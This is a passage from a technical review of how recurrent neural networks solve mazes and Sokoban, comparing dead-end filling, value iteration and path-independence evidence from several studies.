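Bansal and colleagues tested whether networks had learned a long sequence of steps that works only from their usual starting point. They changed the state while networks were solving 13 × 13 mazes by adding random noise to it, replacing it with zeros, or swapping it for the state the network had reached after 50 iterations on a different maze. The table gives the average number of iterations to a solution and the percentage of mazes solved.

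| Network | Undisturbed | Noise added | Set to zero | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recall, ordinary loss | 27.7 (87%) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No recall, progressive loss | 16.9 (95%) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recall, ordinary loss | 23.5 (100%) | 35.7 (100%) | 35.0 (96%) | 33.9 (97%) |
| Recall, progressive loss | 22.1 (100%) | 25.1 (100%) | 22.5 (100%) | 28.8 (100%) |

Two of the failures without recall were inevitable, because zeroing the state erases all the network's information about the maze, and swapping it leaves only information about the wrong maze. The noise result is more informative because the networks failed every time even though the state still contained some information about the correct maze.

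The paper adds the noise after the first iteration and makes the swap after 50. It is inconsistent about when it sets the state to zero, giving 50 iterations in one place and one iteration in another. This doesn't affect the network's later behaviour, because each update depends only on the current state and the input maze, not on how many iterations have run.

With recall and the progressive loss, starting from zeros instead of the initial projection p added less than half an iteration on average, so p is almost unnecessary. Starting from another maze's solution took more than six iterations longer than starting from zeros, because the network took time to remove the wrong marks. The plain version of dead-end filling could not recover from that start, because it never reopens a closed cell and the other maze's solution leaves most cells closed. Value iteration with a discount below 1 could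 recover, since its final values do not depend on where it starts. The network must therefore follow a rule that can reverse earlier decisions, but value iteration is not the only such rule.

Bansal and colleagues also moved the goal two steps closer to the start after 50 iterations, when the network had already solved the maze. Networks with recall corrected their answers within a few iterations. This is a milder test than the swap, because the new solution is the old one with a short piece removed from the end.

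### The same end from any start

These recoveries suggest that the network's state settles as it runs. Bansal and colleagues measured how far the state moved in each iteration. With recall, the movement shrank over the run, even when the input was random noise instead of a maze, but without recall it exploded. They concluded that their networks converge to a fixed point, a state that another iteration leaves unchanged, and therefore need no stopping rule.

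Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, argue that a different property, path independence, matters more. A network is path independent if its long-run behaviour on a given input is the same whatever state it starts from. For example, repeatedly applying the rule "add 1, then halve" is path independent because the result approaches 1 from any starting number. Repeatedly adding 1 is path dependent, since the result depends on the starting number and on how long the rule runs.

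Anil and colleagues' test resembles the swap that Bansal and colleagues performed, but it compares states instead of answers. They run the network on a batch of mazes, restart each maze from the end state of another, and measure whether the new end state points in the same direction as the maze's original one. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. On 13 × 13 mazes, a network that scored 1.00 solved every maze, and one that scored 0.32 solved 87.1%. They then used an optimizer to search for starting states that would make each network fail. The low-scoring network's accuracy fell to 0%, while the other still solved every maze.

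Both networks received the maze at every iteration, so recall alone does not guarantee path independence. They also differed in training depth (8 layers against 32), so comparing them cannot show that path independence caused the better accuracy. Stronger evidence comes from 12 networks that computed running parities. Anil and colleagues retrained them with random starting states for half the examples, and separately with random numbers of iterations. Each change raised both the score and the accuracy. Penalizing path independence lowered both. Anil and colleagues did not report this comparison for mazes, but their best maze network also trained with random starting states for half the examples and with varying numbers of iterations, according to Knutson and colleagues.

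The definition deliberately allows for networks whose states never stop changing. One maze network that Anil and colleagues studied was highly path independent yet ended up repeating a cycle of states indefinitely, and it still solved 99.98% of mazes. When they replaced plain iteration with Broyden's method, a numerical technique for finding fixed points, the network ended in a different cycle, but its accuracy hardly changed.

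The more recent *Equilibrium Reasoners* also trains a network to settle, updating its internal state until it reaches a stable answer. On Sudoku and mazes, extra computation reliably improved the network's accuracy when it had learned to settle well.

### Two alternating states

Knutson and colleagues checked where the earlier networks end up after many iterations. They ran the best maze network from Bansal and colleagues and the best from Anil and colleagues for 3,400 iterations on 100 mazes of each size, then examined the states from iteration 3,001 onwards. Each state is a point in a high-dimensional space, and topological data analysis counts the clusters and loops that these points form. One cluster without a loop means that the network has reached a fixed point, within a small tolerance, while two clusters without loops mean that it is alternating between two states.

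For the Bansal network, the counts were:

| Maze size | One fixed state | Two alternating states | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | 15 | 79 | 6 |
| 19 × 19 | 0 | 88 | 12 |
| 29 × 29 | 0 | 95 | 5 |
| 39 × 39 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 49 × 49 | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| 59 × 59 | 0 | 98 | 2 |

Even on mazes of the training size, the network reached a fixed point only 15 times out of 100. Its other behaviors included jumping back and forth between two loops. The network from Anil and colleagues reached a fixed point on every maze.

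Settling did not make a network more accurate. In a separate test on mazes up to 99 × 99, the Bansal network solved all 100 mazes at every size with 3,000 iterations, while the network that always settled missed some mazes larger than 59 × 59. Knutson and colleagues found no correlation between the kind of end state and accuracy. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Anil network, because its results depend heavily on a memory setting in Broyden's method. With the setting at 40, apparently the original value, the network failed on every 49 × 49 maze, and Knutson and colleagues had to raise the setting to 1,000 to get good results. Some of its remaining errors may come from the solver rather than from what the network learned.

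The alternation is consistent with the shrinking movement that Bansal and colleagues observed. The movement per iteration can fall for a long time and then level off at the distance between the two states. Because it never reaches zero, a program that waits for the state to stop changing could run forever. Recording only every second iteration would make the alternation look like a fixed point.

The answer can stay the same while the state changes because the final layers discard most of the state. They reduce 128 numbers per pixel to a choice between "path" and "not path", so many different states produce the same output. The loss depends only on that output, so training doesn't push the network toward any particular one of these states, or toward staying in one.

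Value iteration with a discount γ below 1 cannot alternate between two value maps like this. Each backup shrinks the distance between any two different maps, but a backup that turned U into V and V into U would leave that distance unchanged. The full state of the Bansal network is therefore not a value map updated by discounted Bellman backups.

Looser resemblances are still possible. Some channels, or some combination of them, could hold steady values while others flip. Without a discount, even exact backups can alternate. For example, suppose two squares have only each other as neighbours and start with values 0 and 1, with no rewards and no goal held fixed. If γ is 1, each square takes its neighbour's value at every step, so the two values keep swapping indefinitely.

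A fixed point would not have been strong evidence for value iteration either, since dead-end filling also ends in a state that further steps leave unchanged. The Bansal network resembles value iteration more closely in its output. After a swap, it still finds the path through its input maze, much as value iteration reaches the same values from any starting map.

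## The evidence that a maze network fills in dead ends

The Bansal network settles on the right path from almost any starting state, but this doesn't reveal how it finds the path. One way to investigate is to plot the network's output after every iteration. The online post with the 33 × 33 maze has such a plot, made in February 2023 with a fresh copy of the network trained on 9 × 9 mazes. It covers 40 iterations on that one 33 × 33 maze and shows, for each pixel, the network's score for "path" minus its score for "not path".

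### Two paints

The post's author inferred a procedure from the plot and described it in terms of paint. Squares with walls on three sides get negative paint, and the start and goal get positive paint. Both paints then spread along the corridors. A junction stays blank until paint has arrived from all but one of its branches. It then turns positive if any of that paint is positive and negative otherwise, and its paint spreads into the last branch. The author later found that maze enthusiasts already called this dead-end filling.

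The two procedures are similar, but plain dead-end filling only closes cells and leaves the route unchanged, whereas the positive paint spreads along the route from both ends. They run as follows in the six-cell maze, where A is the start, D is the goal and F is the tip of the side branch.

| Step | Dead-end filling: closed cells | Two paints: positive | Two paints: negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | A, D | F |
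| 1 | F | A, C, D | E, F |
| 2 | E, F | A, B, C, D | E, F |

The procedures give the same answers, but B and C change only under the paint rule. An observer could therefore tell the procedures apart by watching the corridor rather than the side branch.

The paint rule, as the post states it under the heading "Roughly the algorithm", can turn dead-end cells positive. If the side branch were five cells long instead of two, positive paint would reach B from both sides at step 2 and spread to the cell below B at step 3, although that cell leads only to a dead end. The rule needs an extra condition that keeps positive paint from leaving a junction it has entered from two sides. With that condition, and with the start and goal each at the end of a corridor, the paints give the same final answer as dead-end filling on any maze without loops.

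The evidence comes from one maze, read by eye. The plot also shows only what the final layers compute from the network's 128 channels, which could hold much more information. By iteration 4, the older network from Schwarzschild and colleagues had marked two routes, which suggests plain filling instead. Under plain filling, a wrong route stays open until its dead end closes it, so extra routes are normal halfway through. However, that network lacked recall and may have worked differently.

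### Why mazes without loops need no distances

The training mazes have no loops, so only one route connects the start and goal, and the network doesn't need to compare route lengths. It only has to separate the cells on that route from the rest.

*The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), which uses the filling order as a reference for a different kind of maze-solving network, points out that in a tree maze, meaning a connected maze without loops, dead-end filling removes every cell off the path between the start and the goal. This works because closing a dead end never disconnects the remaining cells, so they always form a smaller tree. Any tree with at least two cells has at least two end cells, meaning cells with a single open neighbour. Filling stops only when no end cell is left except the start and the goal, so those two must then be the only ends. The remaining cells therefore form a single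 path, as in any tree with exactly two ends.

The argument involves no distances or rewards. A network that computed distances and one that filled in dead ends could produce the same labels, so their losses on the training mazes would be equal. Filling in dead ends may still be easier for a convolutional network to learn. It can be done with one bit of state per cell, which means the same thing in a maze of any size, while distances grow with the maze and soon exceed any in the training set.

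### Mazes with loops

Mazes with loops distinguish the two kinds of solver, because shortest-path methods still work on them and dead-end filling does not. Knutson and colleagues made such mazes by generating a loop-free maze and then opening each remaining wall between neighbouring cells with a fixed probability, called the percolation. Since the loop-free maze connects every cell, each extra opening creates a loop. A 9 × 9 maze has 40 places where an opening could go, and the loop-free maze uses 24 of them, which leaves 16 walls. About 15% of mazes this size therefore contain a loop at a percolation of 0.01, and about 81% do at 0.1.

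Dead-end filling fails on every maze with a loop, since it leaves the loop open. The Bansal network's accuracy also fell rapidly once percolation rose above zero. Knutson and colleagues ran the network for 30 iterations and found that further iterations did not change its outputs. This counts against the idea that it was partway through a search for the shortest path, since more iterations would improve such a search. Its wrong answers also still contained the loops from the input. Knutson and colleagues then wrote a dead-end filling program and compared its outputs with the network's on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolations. The outputs matched on 98.8% of the mazes, including mazes where both were wrong.

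Nearly all the evidence in this comparison comes from the mazes with loops. Any correct solver agrees with dead-end filling on a maze without loops, so agreement there shows only that the network solved the maze. On a maze with loops, the network has to reproduce a particular wrong answer pixel by pixel to agree, and there is no reason to expect that from a solver that compares route lengths.

These mazes also help to choose between plain filling and the two paints. In the six-cell maze with the extra open square G, plain filling leaves the ring of B, C, G and E open. Under the paint rule, each of these four squares has two blank neighbours, so none of them receives paint. The post does not cover loops. For the paint rule to match what Knutson and colleagues observed, blank squares would have to end up as "path", whereas plain filling treats them as path from the start.

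Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures may be due to goal misgeneralization, in which a system remains competent outside its training conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Marking the shortest path and marking everything that isn't a dead end give the same labels on every training maze, and the network kept doing the second on mazes with loops. Whether a network that closes dead ends has a goal is debatable. A plainer description is that the network learned an unintended function that matched the intended one in training.

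The network from Anil and colleagues is harder to classify. Its exact agreement with dead-end filling was low, but a maze counts as a mismatch if even a few pixels differ. On large mazes and mazes with many loops, its answers typically looked like those of dead-end filling with some stretches of path missing. Knutson and colleagues take this as a sign that it learned the same method less successfully. It may instead be partly breaking up rings, though a gap in a ring is useful only if it falls in the longer arm.

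A network trained only on loop-free mazes does not always learn to fill in dead ends. Knutson and colleagues also trained IT-Net, a simpler relative of the Anil network. After training only on loop-free mazes, it handled loops better than the other networks they trained. They show two of its answers on mazes with loops, and both are single routes instead of rings. One route has the minimum length of 9, and the other has length 11 where 8 was possible. A network that finds a route but not always the shortest one is doing neither dead-end filling nor exact value iteration.

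### Starts with several neighbours

Dead-end filling should work wherever the start is. If B is the start in the six-cell maze, A and F close at step 1 and E closes at step 2, leaving B-C-D. The argument about trees still holds, because it relies only on the rule never closing the start or the goal.

When Knutson and colleagues stopped requiring the start to be a dead end, the Bansal network's accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 1.00 to 0.72, and the Anil network's from 1.00 to 0.94. The true effect is larger, because some of these mazes still had a dead-end start. Knutson and colleagues drew the start at random from all cells except the goal and its neighbours. The Bansal network solved every 9 × 9 maze with a dead-end start in their other test, so its accuracy on starts with several neighbours must have been below 0.72.

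Accuracy dropped further with each additional neighbour of the start cell, and the errors were often in the start cell or right beside it. The failure rate stayed roughly constant as the mazes grew, which suggests a fault at the start itself. If the network handled junctions badly in general, it would have failed more often on larger mazes, which have more junctions. Some answers did not fit this pattern and were missing large parts of the correct path. Knutson and colleagues found no clear difference between the mazes that the network solved and those it failed to solve.

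The paint rule predicts errors at just this spot. Positive paint moving down a corridor signals that one endpoint lies behind it, and it should continue only if the other endpoint lies ahead. A dead-end start has one exit, so the other endpoint always lies ahead. With B as the start, positive paint leaves in all three directions, and E receives positive paint from B and negative paint from F. If the positive paint overrides the negative, the answer has a wrong pixel next to the start. This explanation is tentative, since it does not account for the missing stretches of path, but it shows how a network could match dead-end filling closely on its training mazes and still fail where dead-end filling succeeds.

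The choice of training mazes matters here, and accounts of it differ. Schwarzschild (2023), in *Deep Thinking Systems*, writes that the generator chose the start and end cells at random, while Knutson and colleagues state that every training maze had a dead-end start. The results fit the second account better. Bansal and colleagues kept only networks with at least 99% training accuracy, and a network that fails 28% of mazes with freely placed starts could hardly have reached that figure if it had trained on such mazes. Schwarzschild's "at random" may have meant a random choice among dead ends.

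Knutson and colleagues describe the restriction as applying to the start but not to the goal. If goals with several neighbours were common in training, the network learned to handle several neighbours at the goal but not at the start. Dead-end filling treats both ends alike, so this difference would be further evidence that the network learned a different rule. The published answer to whether the network has learned dead-end filling is therefore "partially".

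### Retraining with a few loops

If the network learns the elimination strategy because its training mazes have no loops, adding loops to them should change what it learns. Knutson and colleagues tested this with three designs: the Bansal architecture, IT-Net and a 30-layer network without recurrence. They trained each design on 9 × 9 mazes at six percolation values from 0 to 0.99, then tested the networks on mazes of different sizes and percolations.

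Overall accuracy jumped when training percolation rose from 0 to 0.01, especially for the Bansal architecture, even though only about one training maze in seven contains a loop at 0.01, and most of those contain just one. Knutson (2025), in *Generalizing with neural networks on mazes*, takes the jump as evidence that the network switched to emulating a different algorithm. The later paper calls it only a "possible indication" of a switch.

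The caution seems right, because the retrained networks lost much of what had made the original network look algorithmic. Their overall accuracy rose with training percolation, but they extrapolated less well to larger mazes than the network trained without loops, which solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly. The retrained networks also gave less consistent kinds of answers, and Knutson and colleagues could not match these to any known method. The only pattern they found was that performance got worse as the test mazes became less like the training mazes.

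Larger mazes are harder partly because, at a fixed percolation, they have more walls that can be opened and so are more likely to contain loops. A 29 × 29 maze has 196 of these walls, so at a percolation of 0.01 about 86% of mazes that size contain a loop, compared with 15% at 9 × 9. The loops can also be much longer. A network could learn to recognize small rings by shape and remove the longer arm, which would work well at 9 × 9 but fail on rings larger than any in training. This would explain both the jump in accuracy and the poorer extrapolation without a switch to a shortest-path algorithm, although nobody has shown that the retrained networks do this.

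The non-recurrent network is a check on the experiment's design. It cannot run for longer on harder mazes, and it has about ten times as many weights as IT-Net. The two recurrent networks differ in architecture and training method but generalized almost equally well at most training percolations. Knutson and colleagues conclude that the variety of the training mazes matters more than the choice of network.

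### How the network differs from value iteration

For the original Bansal network, trained without loops, the comparison with value iteration comes out as follows.

| | Value iteration | The Bansal network, on the evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| What a square's number means | How much reward is available from there, which falls with distance | Whether the square is on the path |
| Where change begins | At the goal | At dead ends, and probably at the start and goal as well |
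| When a junction changes | As soon as one neighbour offers a better value | When all but one of its branches are decided |
| Two routes of different lengths | The shorter one scores higher | Both stay in the answer |

Dead-end filling differs most clearly from value propagation in the side branches, where value reaches the tip last. In the plotted run, the tips turned negative early and the change spread back towards the junctions.

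Value propagation and dead-end filling differ more deeply in how a junction combines its branches. Value propagation raises a square's value as soon as one neighbour has a good value, whereas dead-end filling can close a cell only after all but one of its exits have closed. A second open exit keeps the cell open, however long or useless the branch it leads to.

The contrast is weaker along the route. If positive paint does spread from the goal, it advances along the corridor as value does, and C changes first in both cases. Someone watching only the squares near the goal could easily mistake paint for value, or value for paint.

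The published plots show only the output, so the hidden channels could still contain a gradient of distances. Looped mazes are better evidence, because the Bansal network keeps the longer arm of a ring, which it could drop if it held usable distances. Any distances it does hold therefore have little influence on its answer.

Dead-end filling is relevant to the safety question of whether trained networks search. The post describes the network as technically a learned optimizer, because it can connect any two points, but too limited to be useful for studying more capable ones. Under the definition from Hubinger and colleagues, it is doubtful that the network is an optimizer at all, since dead-end filling never scores or compares routes.

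### Matching answers and matching steps

The 98.8% figure measures only agreement between the network's outputs and the algorithm's, which Knutson and colleagues call emulation. In a footnote, they distinguish this from a stronger form of agreement, which also requires the intermediate states to match.

Output agreement rules out any method that reliably finds the shortest route in a maze with loops, including breadth-first search with a record of arrival times and value iteration with a correct readout. But it can't distinguish between methods that produce the same final map. Dead-end filling leaves the same cells open regardless of the order in which it closes the others. A program that closed one cell at a time, or explored each branch in full before deciding whether to close it, would therefore match the network's outputs just as well as one that worked on the whole board at once.

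The swap experiment by Bansal and colleagues shows that this gap exists. Their network recovered after receiving the state from a different maze, which plain filling could not do. This difference did not show in the network's outputs on undisturbed runs. A paint rule might also recover, if fresh paint from the dead ends and endpoints could overwrite the old marks. That is one reason to keep it as a candidate despite its trouble with loops.

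Evidence about the intermediate states is thinner. Apart from the plotted run, Knutson and colleagues cite *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms*, by Schwarzschild, McLeish and colleagues (2023), for some evidence that the Bansal network matches dead-end filling in the stronger sense. *NeuralSolver* (2024) gives indirect support from a different recurrent solver. It compares the hidden state at each iteration with the state at the last iteration, and plots which squares have already settled, including in a 61 × 61 maze. The settling appears to start at the dead ends and continue until the network has found the route between the player and the goal. This network has to predict only the player's next move, not the whole path, so the tendency to begin at dead ends does not depend on training with path maps. However, the plots show only when each square settles, and a square could settle early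 for reasons other than the network having ruled it out.

A firmer test would record the iteration at which each off-path cell turns negative, over many mazes, and compare that sequence with the order in which dead-end filling closes the cells. Intervening to hold the tip of a branch open would be a stronger test still. If the network eliminates branches from their tips, the whole branch should stay marked as path. Under value iteration, the same change would have little effect on the route.

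Even if a network's steps closely matched an algorithm's, the network might not follow that algorithm on unfamiliar mazes. *When Intermediate Supervision Doesn't Help* describes recurrent convolutional networks that learned systematic search strategies from step-by-step training. They reproduced the strategies at test time, but their performance collapsed on mazes with different topologies, and they generalized worse than networks trained only on final answers.

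## What the number of iterations reveals about the algorithm

The number of iterations a network needs is another clue to its algorithm. If that number grows with the length of a maze's solution path, the network may be sending a wavefront from one end of the path to the other, since a wave takes longer to travel further. This growth is weak evidence on its own, because information can travel only a limited distance per iteration in any convolutional network, and each of the rival algorithms also takes longer on some mazes.

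### How far a signal can travel

The repeated block of the Bansal network has five convolutions. According to *NeuralSolver*, which used the network as a comparison, all have kernels three pixels wide. Each convolution can move information by one pixel, so information can travel at most five pixels per iteration. Schwarzschild draws each maze square as two pixels by two, so a signal can cover up to 2.5 squares of straight corridor in one iteration.

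He also adds a three-pixel border on each side, which makes a 201 × 201 maze 408 pixels wide. A signal that ignored the walls could cross this image in about 82 iterations, but Bansal and colleagues ran their network for 2,000. The gap suggests that information spreads along the winding corridors, which can be far longer than the image is wide. The evidence is weak, though, because Bansal and colleagues chose the number 2,000 themselves and the network may have finished much earlier.

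Their results on 13 × 13 mazes are more useful because they include the average number of iterations needed to solve a maze. These images are 32 pixels wide, so a signal could cross one in seven iterations. The network with recall and the progressive loss needed 22, so the time a signal takes to cross the image does not explain the whole count. A signal that follows the corridors would explain the extra iterations, but so would a computation that needs several iterations to settle each stretch of the maze.

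The speed limit could also rule out some algorithms on the large mazes. A signal can travel about 10,000 pixels in 2,000 iterations, and by then the network had solved all 100 of the 201 × 201 mazes, apart from a few wrong pixels. If any of their routes is longer than 10,000 pixels, even allowing for diagonal shortcuts at corners, a single wave along the corridor from the goal could not have reached the start in time. A maze of this size has 20,401 open squares, so such a route is possible, but Bansal and colleagues do not report the route lengths.

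This limit does not apply to the network from Anil and colleagues when it runs with Broyden's method, which adjusts each step using sums over the whole state. In principle, a change in one corner can therefore affect the opposite corner immediately.

### Iterations run and iterations needed

*MazeNet* (2024) adapts the Bansal design to the related problem of finding the shortest network of corridors that connects several points. It points out that the original design has no stopping condition, so the user must fix the number of iterations in advance and may choose too few or far too many. MazeNet adds a module that checks the output for an unbroken white path and stops the run when it finds one. Checking the output rather than the hidden state makes sense because Knutson and colleagues found that the hidden state of the Bansal network usually ends up alternating between two values. The natural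 measure of the time a maze needs is the first iteration after which the output stays correct.

The published accuracy peaks do not measure how the number of iterations needed grows with maze size. With recall and the progressive loss, accuracy peaked at iteration 70 on 13 × 13 mazes, more than three times the average solution time, and at iteration 984 on 59 × 59 mazes. The accuracy curves have long flat stretches, and the highest point on a flat stretch can fall almost anywhere along it, so the 14-fold difference between the peaks does not establish a scaling law.

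Even when measured correctly, the number of iterations depends partly on how the network was trained. Bansal and colleagues tested networks with recall on the running parities of 512-bit strings. Accuracy was nearly the same with and without the progressive loss, but the networks trained without it took about twice as many iterations.

The number of iterations used in training also affects how quickly a network must learn to pass information along. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained parity networks on 44-bit strings with ten iterations, or 44 layers. The last output bit depends on the first input bit, 43 places away, so these networks had to pass information along at almost the maximum speed. The maze networks were trained with up to 30 iterations, but a signal can cover the longest possible route in a 9 × 9 maze, 48 squares, in 20. They could therefore learn a slower rule and still solve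 most of their training mazes.

### What each algorithm predicts

The six-cell maze, with route A-B-C-D and side branch B-E-F, shows how the predictions differ. Two variations of the maze each add ten squares, one to the route between C and D and the other to the side branch below F. The table gives the step at which each event happens if changes spread one square per step.

| | Original maze | Route 10 squares longer | Side branch 10 squares longer |
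|---|---|---|---|
| Flood or value reaches the start | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Flood or value map stops changing | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| Dead-end filling stops | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Two paints stop spreading | 2 | 7 | 11 |

A flood or value map can guide an agent at the start, A, as soon as the wave from the goal, D, arrives, which takes as many iterations as there are steps between them. A longer side branch doesn't change that number, but the whole map takes longer to stop changing. Because a change in the maze can affect these two times differently, anyone timing a network has to decide whether to measure until the answer is right or until the state settles.

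The number of iterations dead-end filling takes does not depend on the length of the route. It equals the depth of the deepest dead end, which is the number of squares from the route to the farthest tip of a side branch. If a side branch forks, its junction can be filled only after the longer arm has been filled.

Under the two-paint rule, the number of steps depends on the lengths of both the route and the side branch. Positive paint spreads from both ends of the route and meets in the middle, so making the route ten squares longer adds only five steps. Negative paint spreads only from the tip of the side branch, so it has to cover the branch's full length.

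The two delays can also add up. Suppose a route has two junctions with 40 squares of corridor between them, a side branch of 12 squares at each junction, and the start and goal just outside the junctions. Positive paint stops at each junction until the side branch is decided at step 12, then takes 20 more steps to fill the middle, so the paints stop spreading at step 32. Plain filling stops at step 12, and a wave from the goal reaches the start at step 43.

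The final path map might not show this difference. If the network outputs "path" for squares that have no paint yet, its answer becomes correct as soon as negative paint has covered the side branches, which is almost exactly when plain filling would finish. To distinguish the two, we would need the network's scores for the squares along the route, which should rise as positive paint arrives.

### Mazes that would separate the predictions

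Comparing mazes of the same size separates these algorithms better than comparing small mazes with large ones, because larger mazes usually have both longer routes and deeper dead ends. Every loop-free 13 × 13 maze has 97 open squares, so a longer route leaves fewer squares for dead ends. A network that fills dead ends could therefore solve mazes with longer routes faster.

The extreme case is a single corridor that snakes through the whole maze, with the start at one end and the goal at the other. A wave from the goal would need more than 30 iterations of the Bansal network to reach the start. Two paints, one spreading from each end, would need about half as many to meet. Plain filling would have no dead ends to fill.

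At the opposite extreme, the start and goal are four squares apart, and one winding dead end takes up nearly all the remaining squares. A wave from the goal could arrive in two iterations, while filling would take about as long as the wave did in the first maze. A subtler test would keep the route and the number of open squares fixed, and compare one side branch of 40 squares with ten branches of four. Only the times for filling and negative paint should change much.

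All these mazes can be built without loops and with the start at a dead end, which avoids the two known weaknesses of the Bansal network. Their layouts are still unlike those of typical training mazes, so a failure to solve them would be weak evidence about timing.

Schwarzschild et al., Bansal et al., Knutson et al. and *NeuralSolver* all report accuracy by number of iterations or by maze size. None of them plots the number of iterations needed to solve each maze against its path length or dead-end depth.

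The closest published measurement is for a network that computes parities. Bansal and colleagues let the network solve a 48-bit string, flipped one input bit after 50 iterations, and measured how long the output took to recover. Recovery time fell linearly as the position of the flipped bit approached the end of the string, where a flip affects fewer output bits. This is good evidence that corrections travel at a steady speed. But a string has no side branches, so the result doesn't help us choose between algorithms that treat dead ends differently.

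### Which squares settle first

*NeuralSolver* maps where the hidden state has settled at each iteration, which is a different kind of timing evidence. Its recurrent unit uses a single three-by-three convolution, so information can move at most one pixel per iteration. The corridors and walls in its mazes are one pixel wide.

At iteration 90 on a 35 × 35 image, the dead ends have settled, and the pixels that still differ visibly from their final state trace the route between the player and the goal. A signal that ignored walls could cross the image in 34 iterations, so the route remains unsettled long after information from every part of the maze could have reached it.

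Value iteration starting from zero would produce nearly the reverse order, with squares near the goal settling first. Plain dead-end filling explains why the branches settle from their tips, but not why the route keeps changing. The late changes look more like a second signal, such as positive paint, running along the route once the branches are decided. They could also come from other information in the hidden state that is unrelated to finding the path.

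In the map for a 61 × 61 image, the network predicts the player's correct next move before the full route has emerged. Dead-end filling allows this, because the right move is clear once all the player's other exits are closed, even if distant parts of the maze are undecided. With value iteration, the right move becomes clear only when value reaches the player from the goal, and by then every square on the route has its final value. The example is therefore evidence against value spreading in a wave from the goal, but it is a single maze, and if the player has two exits, a random prediction would be right half the time.

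The same architecture can learn to spread a signal outward from the goal. In a task called GoTo, the player and the goal are in an empty room, and the network again predicts the next move. It predicts "up" by default. A signal spreads from the goal to the squares above it in a rough circle or oval, and if it reaches the player, the prediction changes to "down". The architecture permits either direction of spread, so the direction depends on what the network learned for the task.

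GoTo also shows how timing can mislead even when there is a wave. A player above the goal has to wait longer for the signal the farther away the goal is, whereas a player below the goal gets the correct answer from the default at any distance. A plot of iterations against distance would rise for players above the goal and stay flat for players below it, although the network runs the same procedure for both.

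### How much scaling can show

Any correct solver that moves information a fixed distance per iteration needs more iterations on larger mazes, at least in the worst case. Whether a square lies on the path can depend on one wall at the far side of the maze. If two mazes differ only in that wall, the solver's outputs at the square must be the same until information about the wall has had enough iterations to reach it.

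Schwarzschild and colleagues increased the reach of networks with dilated kernels, which sample pixels further apart and so carry information further in each layer. With these kernels, networks could fit N-bit parity strings using fewer than N layers, which they could not do with ordinary kernels. On 13 × 13 mazes, dilation raised the accuracy of 20-layer recurrent networks from 12.7% to 33.6%. Some of the steps that seem to be needed for reasoning are thus needed to carry information further. But reach is not sufficient, since recurrent networks did far better on longer parity strings than non-recurrent ones with the same reach.

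If an experiment varied path length and dead-end depth separately, the timings could be strong evidence against either plain filling or a wave from the goal. They could not distinguish a reachability flood from value iteration, because both wavefronts advance at the same rate. The slope alone also could not distinguish one wave from two waves that start at opposite ends and travel at half the speed. Settling those questions requires looking at where the changes begin and what values they produce.

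## The DRC Sokoban agent and the evidence that it plans

Most of the evidence about how the maze networks work comes from their outputs. For DRC, the Sokoban agent, researchers have also decoded the hidden state during play and altered it to see whether the agent's moves change. DRC learned under harder conditions than the maze networks, because it never saw a solution and learned only from rewards.

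### A game of irreversible pushes

In Sokoban, the player moves up, down, left or right around a walled floor and has to get every box onto a target. Stepping into a box pushes it one square, as long as the square beyond is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box against a straight wall can only slide along it, so it can't reach a target unless there is one along that wall. A box can also block a corridor that the player needs later. Play continues after any of these mistakes, and a player who looks only one move ahead will make them often.

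Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the DRC and trained it on Boxoban, a large collection of computer-generated levels. Each level is a 10 × 10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outermost squares are always walls, which leaves 8 × 8 squares for play. The main training set has 900,000 "unfiltered" levels. There are also medium and hard sets, which contain levels that a small DRC and a full-sized DRC, respectively, failed to solve in ten attempts.

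Much of the later evidence comes from a replication by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their agent gets +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step. Solving a level in 30 steps therefore earns 14 points for the boxes and the finish and loses 3 for the steps. Guez and colleagues report the same rewards, except for a step penalty of 0.01. Both groups trained with a discount of 0.97 per step.

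### Three layers and three ticks

DRC(3,3), the version that both groups studied most closely, has three recurrent layers and passes through them three times per game step. Each pass is a tick. In the replication, one game step works as follows:

1. Two convolutions turn the image of the board into 32 channels.
2. Three convolutional LSTM layers process these channels in turn. Each layer stores 32 channels of memory, called the cell state, and outputs another 32.
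3. The third layer's output goes back into the first layer, and the pass repeats with the same weights until the network has completed three ticks.
4. A readout combines the final output from all squares and produces a probability for each of the four moves. It also produces a single number, an estimate of the total future reward.

The cell states carry over to the next game step, so the network doesn't have to start again after every move. At each square, a layer updates its memory c and its output h by

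$$c' = f \odot c + i \odot \tanh(u), \qquad h' = o \odot \tanh(c')$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching numbers. Convolutions compute u, f, i and o from the encoded board, the layer's previous output and the output of the layer before it. As in the path planning network of Lee and colleagues, f and i are the gates for old memory and for the new input u, and o scales the output. The network receives the encoded board again at every layer and tick, much like a maze network with recall.

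Convolutions in these layers can carry information one square per layer, or three squares per tick. A separate, faster pooling connection takes the average and maximum of each output channel over the whole board and feeds a weighted mix of them to every square at the next tick. The mix is the same for every square, so it doesn't directly indicate where something is on the board.

This design doesn't encode the rules of Sokoban or simulate moves, so researchers call the agent model-free. During training, the network plays levels, and the learning algorithm makes a move more likely if it led to more reward than the network had predicted. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network with 1.29 million weights for two billion game steps. It solved 99.3% of unfiltered test levels and 76.6% of medium ones.

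### Behaviour typical of a planner

Guez and colleagues judged planning by its effects rather than its mechanism. They argued that a planner should generalize to new situations, learn from relatively little data and benefit from extra thinking time.

DRC(3,3) solved 80% of unfiltered test levels after 20 million game steps, when none of the other designs tested had passed 25%. After a billion steps it solved 99%, while a value iteration network adapted to Sokoban solved 56%. The value iteration network's weak result is understandable because the network keeps one value per square, whereas how promising a Sokoban position is depends on where all the boxes are.

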